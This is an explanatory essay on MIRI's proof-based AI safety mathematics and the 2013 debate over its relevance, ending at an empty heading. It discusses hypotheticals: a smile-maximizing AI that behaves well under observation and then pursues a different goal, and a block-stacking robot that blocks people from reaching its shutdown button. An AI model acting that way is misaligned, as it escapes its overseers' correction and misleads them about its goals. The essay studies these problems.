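Löb's theorem is useful in the third result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns one more point than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. So two rational players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

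The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects even against a program that implements the same idea in slightly different code. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because if both programs simulate each other, neither finishes.

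*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used proofs to get around both difficulties. Its program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. So if PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it may seem equally possible that neither would find a proof that the other cooperates. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, if PA proves φ, then φ is true. The definition can be expressed in PA, so PA proves this if-then sentence, □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev discovered this result, and Barasz and colleagues printed the proof from his unpublished draft with his permission.

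The two programs don't have to be copies of each other. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so PA proves □B → A and □A → B. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each separately, and the two implications then give both A and B. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B), so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate. The programmers can use different languages, and even different theories as long as the theories have enough in common.

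The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. By the same argument, a program that defects only when it can prove that its opponent defects would defect against itself.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, even though defecting would score higher. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating with an opponent X only if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Without that axiom, FairBot would fail the second test. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove this because it cannot prove its own consistency.

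The table shows the row program's move and its points against each opponent. CooperateBot is the program that always cooperates.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C, 2 | C, 2 | C, 2 | D, 1 | 7 |
| **PrudentBot** | C, 2 | C, 2 | D, 3 | D, 1 | 8 |
| **CooperateBot** | C, 2 | C, 0 | C, 2 | C, 0 | 4 |
| **DefectBot** | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 3 | D, 1 | 6 |

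The totals depend on which agents are playing. PrudentBot leads FairBot by one point, but without CooperateBot the two would tie.

Barasz and colleagues argued against the view, which some readers may hold, that it is a virtue to cooperate with somebody who always cooperates. They gave the example, which they admit is facetious, of a person with a cold. The virus could have mutated into something worse but didn't, so in a sense it has cooperated, yet nobody thinks the person should repay the virus by going out and infecting people. The example illustrates the point that something whose behaviour doesn't depend on yours has no claim to be repaid.

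They also proved that a program of this type must consider how its opponent treats third parties if it is to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Take a program that cooperates with FairBot and considers only how its opponent behaves towards it. PA proves that FairBot cooperates with this program, and also that CooperateBot does. The program can't distinguish the two, so it must cooperate with both.

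No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be best and found more obstacles, such as a "TrollBot" that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot. They left open both that question and what happens in games with more players, where programs would have to bargain over how to divide a prize. They cautioned that their results don't show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice, since the perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial.

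### Who checked the results

The results about program cooperation received the most checking. Two of the six authors wrote and published a program that works out how any two players of this type will behave, so a reader can check the table without following the proofs. A version of the work also appeared at a 2014 workshop on interaction between agents with no prior coordination, though workshop review is usually a weaker check than a journal's.

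FairBot as defined searches through infinitely many proofs, and a real program has to stop. Barasz and colleagues stated that versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length were well known and that their own results would carry over. Andrew Critch, whom they had thanked for comments, supplied the details in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His FairBotₖ looks only at proofs up to length k, and it still cooperates with itself if k is large enough. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, a leading peer-reviewed journal in the field, published a later version in 2019.

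Other researchers found different ways for programs to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) compares proof-based programs with one that cooperates a small fraction of the time and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. The small chance of cooperating without running the opponent stops the simulations from going on forever. This method is much simpler than searching for proofs, and the note shows that the two kinds of program cooperate with each other. It also describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's.

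Christiano presented the work on probability in the Logic at Harvard series in October 2013, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). Philosophers working on self-referring probabilities also noticed it. The journal article *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* cites the 2013 draft but takes a different approach, in which some sentences have a range of probabilities instead of an exact value.

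Readers on LessWrong mostly found mistakes in the explanations. In comments on *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, one reader showed that the rule about contradictions follows from the other two rules of coherence. Another questioned the walkthrough's version of the reflection principle, which had "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b" in its first half, because a sentence of probability 1 would then make P certain that the sentence's probability is both above and below 1. The *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* ends with a list of typing errors in the tiling paper. The most serious fault in the mathematics, the unsound sequence, was discovered at the institute's own workshops.

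### Weaver's version of trust

Weaver, who held a university post, finished his paper on the last day of the institute's December 2013 workshop and thanked the participants for their discussion.

Much of *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* concerns a machine that may act once it has proved some sentence A. If an assistant that uses the same theory reports a proof of A, Löb's theorem again forces the machine to check the whole proof itself. Letting the machine act once it has proved "A is provable" doesn't fully solve the problem, because it might prove only "either A is true or A is provable" and still be unable to act, since it can't prove either one separately.

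Weaver's solution is a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect justification. In his system, A implies that A is assertible, but not the reverse, and this prevents the contradiction. The system can even express the sentence "This sentence is not assertible." It proves that sentence false, and beyond that can prove only that if the sentence were assertible, a contradiction would be assertible too.

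The system proves that everything it proves is assertible. The designers then add a rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. This lets the machine act on its assistant's reports and on the awkward either-or sentence. If the theory itself asserted that everything it proves is true, Löb's theorem would make it inconsistent, so Weaver puts that trust in the designers' rule instead.

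The rule is safe only if the starting theory is sound, and Weaver proved that under this condition the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic assertible. Consistency isn't enough. PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but Weaver's system built on it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible and would then permit anything.

Weaver thought that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions for successors that act independently were clever but "have a nonstandard flavor", and that this was probably unavoidable without changing the problem. His own proposal for such successors also has this flavor. All the agents share a theory, and each may act if it proves that the action makes the goal assertible to a certain degree. The degree starts at an unspecified number κ and drops by one with each successor. He suggested thinking of κ as a very large number.

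### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Participants in the workshops of late 2013 also worked on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. The probability function P in the reflection result doesn't help with this because no program can compute it. In 2016 researchers at MIRI published a method called logical induction, which a computer can run, at least in principle.

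Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical sentences. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is eventually proved, and its price today is φ's probability today. Each day, a slow theorem prover settles a few more sentences. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader who works at a reasonable speed (in polynomial time) and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Philosophers had long argued that rational beliefs should not allow a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose. The criterion weakens this demand to one that a program can meet, since the market can lose money at first as long as no such trader can profit without limit.

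For example, a long list of sentences might each state that a certain far-off digit of π is a 7. About one in ten will be true, and nobody has a quick way to tell which. If the price stayed at 50 cents, a trader who sold shares in every sentence would make about 40 cents on each on average, and the total profit would grow without limit. So the price must settle near 10 cents, even though each sentence is already true or false.

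Such a market can also handle self-reference. Prices approach 50 cents for sentences stating that their own price on a given day will be below 50 cents. The market also has a form of the self-trust that P lacked. Conditional on its price for φ being above 90 cents on some chosen later day, its present probability for φ is at least about 0.9. The threshold has to be slightly blurred, so that a price just below it counts in part, because otherwise sentences like H would break the principle.

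For beliefs, this is a step past the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, because the market's current prices can be based on its later, better-informed prices without a proof that those are sound. The market also assigns a growing probability to PA producing no contradiction within any reasonable number of steps. The probability it assigns to PA being consistent never reaches 1, so the result does not contradict Gödel's theorem.

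But all these guarantees are about the long run, so they don't establish how good the prices are on a particular day, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. An agent needs to decide whether to build a successor, and the successor's choices will change what the agent later observes, whereas prices for digits of π don't affect the digits.

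### What is solved and what is open

| Problem | What has been proved | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A theory that can talk about the truth of its own sentences | A probability function that describes itself to any degree of accuracy exists | No program can calculate it, and it cannot believe in its own reliability |
| Endless successors that act only on proof | Possible for goals that a single bad event would refute | Goals without a deadline, where agents may procrastinate |
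| Probabilities for unproved mathematics | An algorithm that meets the logical induction criterion | Guarantees for any particular day, and usable speed |
| Cooperation between programs that read each other's code | Proved for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including with limited proof length | Bargaining, larger groups, and a standard for the best program |
| Endless successors that act on probability | Basic results under strong assumptions | The same results for an agent that has to learn |

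Work on tiling has continued on the topic in the last row. In 2025, Demski and colleagues made assumptions about how well an agent can predict the choices of its later self. The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience* try to relax one of these, that the agent knows exactly which action its successor will think best. Any error in the agent's estimate carries over into its judgment of the successor without growing. For the agent to tile, the error must still shrink to zero as the agent learns, and the notes don't show that it will. Self-modification is the difficult case, because it changes what the agent will see.

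Logicians outside the institute have studied a related limit. *Self-referential theories* (2020) reviews work on idealised machines that state only truths. Such a machine cannot know both that it is truthful and exactly which program it is. Timothy Carlson proved that it can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, if it doesn't know which one. His result is of little use for an AI that rewrites itself, because such an AI has to read its own code.

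A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for people to work on tiling, asked whether tackling the Löbian obstacle was worth the added difficulty, since safety might be easier to prove if designers kept the top level of a system fixed and let everything below it become very powerful. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a similar design for a present-day self-modifying system. The main model stays frozen, and the system may change only a small attachment and the surrounding software. Each change must pass a statistical test that draws on a fixed error budget. The budget addresses Yudkowsky's original worry that small risks add up over many rewrites, and the design avoids the Löbian obstacle because the system never has to approve a new version of its own judge. The drawback is that the tests can choose only among kinds of behaviour the frozen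 model already has.

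## Whether the theorems bear on AI as it is built

A logician can accept every step of the tiling paper and still doubt that it has anything to do with future AI. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three people with doubts of this kind: Karnofsky, who had called the meeting; Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford; and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there. Karnofsky said that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often agreed that MIRI's strategy was bad, but that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

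MIRI's published transcript is edited and paraphrased, and runs to 62 pages. In January MIRI (2014) added a summary of twelve disagreements. Steinhardt wrote the first version, and Yudkowsky thought it expressed several of his views badly. MIRI published the summary, with Steinhardt's wording alongside Yudkowsky's replies, once all five participants were happy with it.

### Karnofsky's three questions

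Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly build its own Friendly AI or produce results for anyone to use. He also asked whether its technical problems were likely to be useful in either case, and whether it was attracting the people who mattered most.

Yudkowsky had never had much hope of making an AGI project's machine safe by handing the project a set of results thirty years later. He thought the project would have to work with unusual care from the start, though it didn't have to be MIRI's own. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design quite differently from programs that only have to work. Muehlhauser thought the quickest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and specialised programs. If so, MIRI was studying a kind of machine it did not expect others to build.

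Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for one small team and needed a whole academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't see how everybody could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody building an unsafe AGI five years earlier. Muehlhauser added that knowledge about Friendly AI might help people build AGI, so some of the work might have to stay private.

After several hours, Karnofsky moved the group to a room with a whiteboard because the discussion kept drifting. He said he still had no straight answer on whether safety had to be built in from the ground up. The group had not yet discussed whether MIRI's research agenda was good.

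### Proof or statistics

Yudkowsky wanted proof because any change to a program's algorithms might ruin it, and because tests run before it became superintelligent would be poor evidence of what it would do afterwards, a problem he called "context change".

Steinhardt thought that a system as complex as a general AI called for statistical methods. According to MIRI's summary, he held that these can be robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt replied that the comparison didn't generalise, because a Mars rover works in a very restricted environment.

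Yudkowsky wanted to prove theorems about an AI's reasoning, not about the outside world. He thought ordinary logic was a bad fit for the world, so the AI would reason about it with probabilities. It might prove, for example, that a new version of itself would still revise its beliefs in roughly the right way, however uncertain those beliefs were.

Yudkowsky was also willing to use statistical parts in a Friendly AI. Amodei asked about a vision system from Google, based on something like a neural network, and Yudkowsky was basically happy to include it as long as it only formed beliefs and its algorithm was well understood. He wanted more rigour for anything that chose actions, and most of all for anything that chose changes to the AI itself.

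Steinhardt's best objection was that an AI may have no separate critical part. He said hardly any of the brain's decisions come from a single place, and that the brain contains no small computational core. If an AI's decisions are spread out in the same way, nobody can pick out the critical part and prove theorems about it. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had made the brain robust to the conditions it had met, and that people can't edit their own code.

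Steinhardt later published a long defence of statistical guarantees, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. One of his targets was the belief that such guarantees hold only when new cases resemble old ones. Suppose a gambler knows nothing about horses but hears N advisers before each race and learns afterwards how each of them did. By giving more weight to advisers who have done well, the gambler can end up almost level with the best of them. In the usual form of the result, the average shortfall after T races is at most

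√(ln N / 2T)

times the gap between the best and worst possible result of a bet. With a billion advisers, that is about 0.10 after 1,000 races and 0.03 after 10,000. The races don't have to resemble each other, and the guarantee holds even if an enemy chooses the winners.

So statistics can do without the assumption that Yudkowsky objected to. But the result limits only the average loss, so the loss in any single race can still be terrible. That is little comfort if one mistake by a superintelligent machine could be irreversible. The gambler also learns the true loss from each bet, while an AI's owners might be unable to tell a good result from one that only looked good. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would deal with an example from their October conversation, and doubted that it could.

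### An AI that makes people smile

The example was an AI whose goal is to produce smiles, although its programmers don't know this. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy. The programmers watch it do this 10,000 times and conclude that it makes people happy. Then it becomes able to manufacture smiling faces directly and fills the universe with tiny ones.

If the 10,000 trials were a fair sample of everything the AI would ever do, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident that it failed less than about once in 3,300 attempts. But an AI whose goal was happiness would have behaved the same way in every trial, so anyone who thought the two goals equally likely beforehand should still think so after 10,000 successes.

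Amodei and Steinhardt thought this AI very strange, because making people smile requires a detailed model of what causes smiles, yet the AI's goal was so crude. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between happiness and smiles perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had only a record of its behaviour.

Steinhardt then argued that the world changes constantly, even before anyone builds a superintelligence, so an AI that can't cope with change won't last long enough to become one. Amodei made a similar point about false beliefs: perhaps many AIs that could otherwise end the world would first make some basic mistake about how it works, and so never become a threat.

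Their argument is a good one for an AI with a faulty picture of the world. If an AI depends on a web page and the address changes, it stops working and its owners notice. The smiling AI's picture of the world is accurate, though, and it achieves its own goal better after the change than before. Yudkowsky granted that a safe AI has to work, but he argued that an AI can work without being safe.

The example is weaker where it assumes that the programmers can see only the AI's behaviour. Amodei thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to look inside an AI and how much effort people would put into doing so. Yudkowsky agreed that Friendly AI would be easier than he expected if the inner workings of AI systems turned out to be easy to read. He didn't count on this, because he thought researchers look first for algorithms that work and only then try to understand them.

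### Why a wrong goal is harder to notice

Steinhardt asked why goals should be more fragile than beliefs. Yudkowsky answered that with beliefs "reality bites back". An AI that thinks objects fall upwards will make bad predictions, and the healthy parts of the system can detect the error. If an error changes a tenth of its goals, the rest of the system gets no sign that anything is wrong.

In the simulated railway, suppose a fault changes the program's goal from "no trains collide" to "no trains collide on weekdays". Its forecasts remain accurate, so it can predict a Sunday collision to the minute, but it has no reason to prevent it.

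Steinhardt accepted much of this but thought there was a way round it. Programmers could give the AI a rule, which he and Yudkowsky called a meta-utility function, for working out its goal from evidence about people. Any mistake about the goal would then be a mistake about people that evidence could correct. He pointed to programs that infer an expert driver's preferences, such as smooth road over bumpy road, by observing them drive. Yudkowsky replied that in those cases programmers had already sorted the roads into types and listed the possible preferences. He didn't expect commercial work to get from there to abstract human values.

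Steinhardt and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI would form the right concepts by itself. Steinhardt thought an AI that predicted people well would have to distinguish the reasons they agree to things, such as careful thought, an emotional appeal or direct interference with their brains. He thought one of its thousands of concepts would therefore be what people really want. Yudkowsky thought that prediction required only a concept of what makes people say yes, including every way of fooling them. Steinhardt said that even if he was right, someone would still have to connect the right concept to the AI's actions.

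Yudkowsky expected the meta-utility function to be a tenth of the work on Friendly AI. The rest would be making sure the function survived the AI's changes to itself, which is the problem the tiling paper addresses. The difference between beliefs and goals is a good reason to worry that damage to a goal would go unnoticed, but a much weaker reason to think that proof is the remedy, since better ways of inspecting the AI might also reveal the damage.

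### Reflection and the choice of mathematicians

At the start of the meeting Steinhardt had doubted that AI researchers regarded reflection, meaning an AI's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He also thought that MIRI worked on the Löbian obstacle because any self-improving AI would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky told him that this was a misunderstanding, and that it was entirely possible that the eventual theory of AI would never run into the obstacle or that the obstacle had a very simple solution.

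He had picked it because it was "crisp and mathy", and because he found it extremely hard to split off any piece of Friendly AI that other people could work on. Steinhardt had heard him call it "not a big obstacle" several times and thought he meant a small one. Steinhardt admitted that he had only skimmed the tiling paper, and he mostly agreed with the reason once he understood it.

Yudkowsky's candour makes the charge of irrelevance harder to dismiss. MIRI had chosen the problem partly because it was clear, and a clear problem can attract mathematicians without being important. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn a goal that it was supposed to have but did not yet know. Yudkowsky thought such problems were worth writing up, but he had none as sharply defined as the Löbian obstacle.

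Steinhardt also doubted whether mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He explained part of this doubt in January, in notes from a second conversation with Muehlhauser (MIRI, 2014). He said that people who analyse programs were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement. Writing a formal requirement that matched what people wanted was much harder, and few researchers tried because they saw no good way to begin. He didn't expect decision theory, one of MIRI's main subjects, to be relevant. Muehlhauser leaned the same way, and thought that research on generating programs automatically from specifications might be more useful.

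Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who actually worked on AI. Yudkowsky worried that such researchers, unlike specialists in computer security, rarely asked how their ideas for Friendly AI could fail. But Steinhardt said that his own adviser, an academic, was always telling him to criticise his ideas more. Amodei objected that all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, a field whose importance was itself in dispute.

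### A shutdown button that nobody can reach

Late in the meeting Yudkowsky proposed a problem he thought was concrete. He wanted a design for an agent that keeps its shutdown button however often it rewrites itself. Steinhardt suspected that known techniques already solved it. He described a program that reads a signal every thousand steps or so and stops at once if the signal is 1. Programmers can add such a check to any algorithm, with a modest loss of speed, and prove that it works.

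Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied. Suppose the program controls a robot that wants to build the highest possible stack of red blocks. If somebody reaches for the shutdown button, the robot will put its hand in the way, because shutting down would stop the stack from growing. The signal never becomes 1, so the theorem is still true. It took them many more exchanges to agree on what the problem was. Steinhardt then said that the hard version depended on other unsolved problems, such as how to describe an AI as part of the world it reasons about.

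In this exchange Yudkowsky made the same objection to Steinhardt's theorem that critics made to MIRI's work. The theorem was correct but did not cover what mattered. Yudkowsky found this gap through an informal argument about future AI, by imagining how a machine with a goal would behave, and checking the proof could not have revealed it.

The case that the Löbian obstacle matters assumes that some future AI will rewrite the part of itself that makes decisions, that it will need something close to proof before it does so, and that real machines will share the difficulties of an idealised agent. Any logician can check the theorem, but nobody could check these assumptions in 2013. The relevance of MIRI's theorems therefore depends on the kind of reasoning that Karnofsky had found too vague in 2012, though MIRI had since stated it more precisely.

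Every guarantee is a theorem that follows from assumptions, as a post on a statistics blog, *Guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019), points out. MIRI conceded much the same in the title of *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published three weeks before the meeting. The piece opens with a code that Michael Rabin devised in 1979. Rabin proved that an attacker could break the code only by factoring a very large number. The proof does not show that factoring is hard, but there is good evidence that it is, because many able people have looked for a fast method and failed. No comparable evidence supported the premises of the tiling paper.

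In 2026 companies make the leading AI systems by training large neural networks on text and other data, then training them further on human judgments and on tasks that a computer can score. They evaluate the results mainly by testing, and nobody has proved what goals such a network will pursue.

Yudkowsky said in October 2013 that neural networks had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt corrected him, calling them "the hottest thing around". The Löbian obstacle applies to agents that act only on proof, so it does not hinder neural networks. Context change applies to them much more directly, because their makers rely on a record of past behaviour. Yudkowsky said at the meeting that the algorithms of the time didn't worry him much, but would if run on a computer the size of the moon.

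### What would have changed their minds

Yudkowsky named several possible discoveries and said how he would take them.

| If this turned out to be true | Yudkowsky's reaction |
|---|---|
| The Löbian obstacle is irrelevant to Friendly AI | Probable already |
| Work on the obstacle taught nothing about reflection | Sad, but plausible |
| Self-modification is the wrong way to approach AI | Much less probable, but possible |
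| The intelligence explosion is the wrong thing to worry about | His jaw would drop |
| AI disasters come gradually, each somewhat bigger than the last | He would be much more hopeful that civilisation could cope |
| A government agency has secretly been working on Friendly AI for years | He would have been wrong that nobody was working on it |

The first four rows show how little of his view depended on the mathematics. He would not have been very surprised to learn that the theorem was irrelevant to AI as it is built, and he could have kept almost all his other beliefs. So even an immediate refutation of the theorems' relevance could not have tested his larger claims.

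Yudkowsky's critics were less specific about what would prove them wrong. Karnofsky believed that academics would do good work on Friendly AI if somebody got them interested. Yudkowsky was sceptical, and Karnofsky admitted that neither belief was testable. Steinhardt said that he might be wrong about how much statistics could do, but he didn't say what evidence would show it.

### Theory that comes before its use

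*From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, published on 4 November, a week after the meeting, was MIRI's best answer to the charge of irrelevance. Muehlhauser's example was causation. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. Muehlhauser thought the problems of Friendly AI were at various stages of the same progression.

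He wrote that the tiling paper only turned a "toy" version of one piece of the problem into mathematics, so that researchers could study it formally. He also warned that people are bad at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. For example, some very sophisticated thinkers had wrongly called Solomonoff induction, a formal method for predicting any sequence of data, a perfect theory of learning from experience.

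*Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* cites a precedent from computer security for early work on AGI. Researchers successfully studied covert channels, which let programs pass information through routes not meant for communication, decades before anyone saw them in use. The article says nobody knows whether early work on AGI will prove as useful.

These precedents show that early theory can be useful, but they are successes chosen in hindsight, and theories that never found a use are easy to forget. Doctors and economists could also test whether Pearl's methods helped, because they already had data and wanted to know about causes, but nobody in 2013 had a self-rewriting AI on which to try the tiling results.

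A more modest defence is that the mathematics cleared up confusions, whether or not anyone used it. At the meeting Yudkowsky mentioned Christiano's interpretation of the work on probability, which was that a theory's inability to define its own truth might result only from demanding infinite precision. That idea could interest people who don't care about AI, but it is a small achievement for a charity that existed to prevent a catastrophe.

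Karnofsky thought, as he had in 2012, that people should wait for better AI to help with the philosophical problems, in a laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky feared that there might be no time left by then. MIRI later acknowledged, in an account of its approach, that it was handicapped by having no smarter-than-human machines to work with. If the institute was right that progress might be sudden, starting early made sense despite the low chance of success, but Karnofsky's plan was better if progress was gradual.

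In January Muehlhauser and Steinhardt found some middle ground. Steinhardt suggested starting with existing systems and working up to harder and harder ones. He didn't think it was a "slam-dunk" that people had to prove systems safe, but he wanted more flexible methods that mixed logic with probability. Muehlhauser imagined an AI with a small, formally verified core that makes the decisions, surrounded by unverified parts. His model was seL4, the core of an operating system, which Gerwin Klein had verified without verifying the software around it. He thought a verified core a few orders of magnitude larger might be possible within a couple of decades. The plan requires an AI with a separate core, which a large neural network does not obviously have.

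Others have continued to argue for proof. In February 2013, Self-Aware Systems' *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* called it the best current technique for guaranteeing that a system is safe. *Provably safe systems* (2023) criticized many researchers for seeming resigned to treating AI as a black box. It proposed using interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network is computing, to turn the network's contents into formal descriptions that people can reason about. If this can be done for a large network, it would supply the transparency that Yudkowsky hadn't counted on.

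Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) set out a programme for ARIA, a British government research agency, that combined proofs with scientific models of the world. In August 2026 the agency moved the programme into a broader research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. Yudkowsky had wanted proofs about an AI's reasoning but not its surroundings, whereas Dalrymple wanted assurance about how AI systems would interact with real systems and populations. Proofs about such interactions can be no better than the model of the world they use, but people can test that model before relying on it.

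## Later judgments by funders, reviewers and the institute itself

Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt still had doubts about MIRI's mathematics after the October 2013 meeting. Three years later, all three took part in a formal review of that work. By then the institute had some of the endorsements that Karnofsky had found lacking in 2012, although most of the endorsers did not comment on its theorems.

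### Concern, arguments and mathematics

Muehlhauser's best evidence of outside respect in 2012 was that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed AI risk and Friendly AI in the leading AI textbook. They evidently thought the arguments worth explaining to students. But they wrote those pages before the work on the Löbian obstacle appeared, so the textbook is not evidence for or against that work.

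Russell went further in May 2014, when he joined the physicist Stephen Hawking and two others in a newspaper article warning that advanced AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. By 2017 he had made the problem of giving AI the right values a central theme of his research. His colleagues worked on how to build a machine that lets people correct it, a question MIRI had also been asking. Russell therefore endorsed MIRI's concern and much of its argument, but far fewer academics supported its theory of agents that reason about themselves.

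The most famous endorsements came in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, warned the public about AI. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. MIRI (2024) thought the warnings and the statement had been pivotal in getting people to take the danger seriously. But signatories did not need to have read anything by the institute, and Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had spent much of the 2013 meeting disputing MIRI's reasons for doing mathematics.

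### Five results and their reviewers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose executive director was Karnofsky, tried to assess the quality of MIRI's mathematics. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All five came from Agent Foundations, the research agenda MIRI had published in 2014, which continued the work of the 2013 workshops. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older results that Christiano had helped to produce, since he was now one of its technical advisers.

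The other advisers were Amodei, Steinhardt and Christopher Olah, a machine learning researcher. Two advisers and one or two outside reviewers read each of the four written papers. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was not yet written up and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

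The outsiders had the fewest ties to the institute but knew little about AI risk. The advisers knew much more, but Steinhardt and Amodei had already argued against MIRI's approach, and Christiano had worked with the institute.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviewers' opinions of the three completed papers. Before the reviewers started, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, estimated the chances of a good outside review. He published those estimates with his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

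| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisers' ratings as safety research | Soares's chance of a "good" outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | An important milestone that about 20 people in the world could have begun at once | "Fairly typical" from one, "less promising than usual" from the other | 10% |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Clearly written and apparently correct, but not very interesting or impressive | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" | 20% |
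| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Gaps in the proofs, and a main result that a graduate student could derive in a day or two | Either "less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" | 8% |

### A working version of the tiling problem

The first paper in the table, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is the closest to the work of 2013. HOL is a formal logic in which computers check proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that lets HOL reason about its own proofs, as a program would have to do before installing a new version of itself. To make n such updates, a program needs the assumption that n extremely large sets exist, one inside another. If a statement can be proved in the copy of HOL inside HOL by assuming n of these sets, it is true provided that n + 1 exist. Each update therefore uses up one level, as in the earlier chain of four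 theories, but this version runs on a computer.

The outside reviewer admired this but noticed that nobody had yet used it on a program that updates itself. The software also lacked a proof checker that could run inside HOL, which such a program would need.

The advisers mainly doubted the work's relevance. One thought that an AI that judged its own reliability by the sort of evidence people use would probably never encounter the problem. The other expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped. This adviser added that if people did build an AI that worked by proving theorems, they could give it enough extra axioms for any chosen number of successors.

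Soares agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not run on logic, but argued that a rule of thumb approximating a method that fails will probably fail too. He also didn't want to settle for a large finite number of successors, because the institute was studying the obstacle as a symptom of a deeper gap in theories of reasoning. His argument is much the same as Yudkowsky's 2013 comparison with chess and has the same weakness.

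### Gaps in a proof

The other two papers concern probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Outside reviewers thought the method in "Inductive Coherence" was hopelessly slow, and one suspected that its user could never tell how close the current probability was to the final one. An adviser raised a more serious concern about safety, that a program could meet the paper's standard and still be certain of something false, as long as it would correct the mistake after enough further computing.

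A reviewer of the paper on delays found that its proof took a formula that holds only for a number fixed in advance and applied it to a number that depended on chance. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares had said beforehand that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. He now admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. In this case, outside review gave the institute the sort of prompt correction that Karnofsky had asked for.

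Soares agreed that neither paper was very compelling alone. One method respected the logical links between statements, and the other learned from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. MIRI was interested in the conflict between the simplest ways of doing these two things, and resolving it led to logical induction.

### What a lukewarm review could prove

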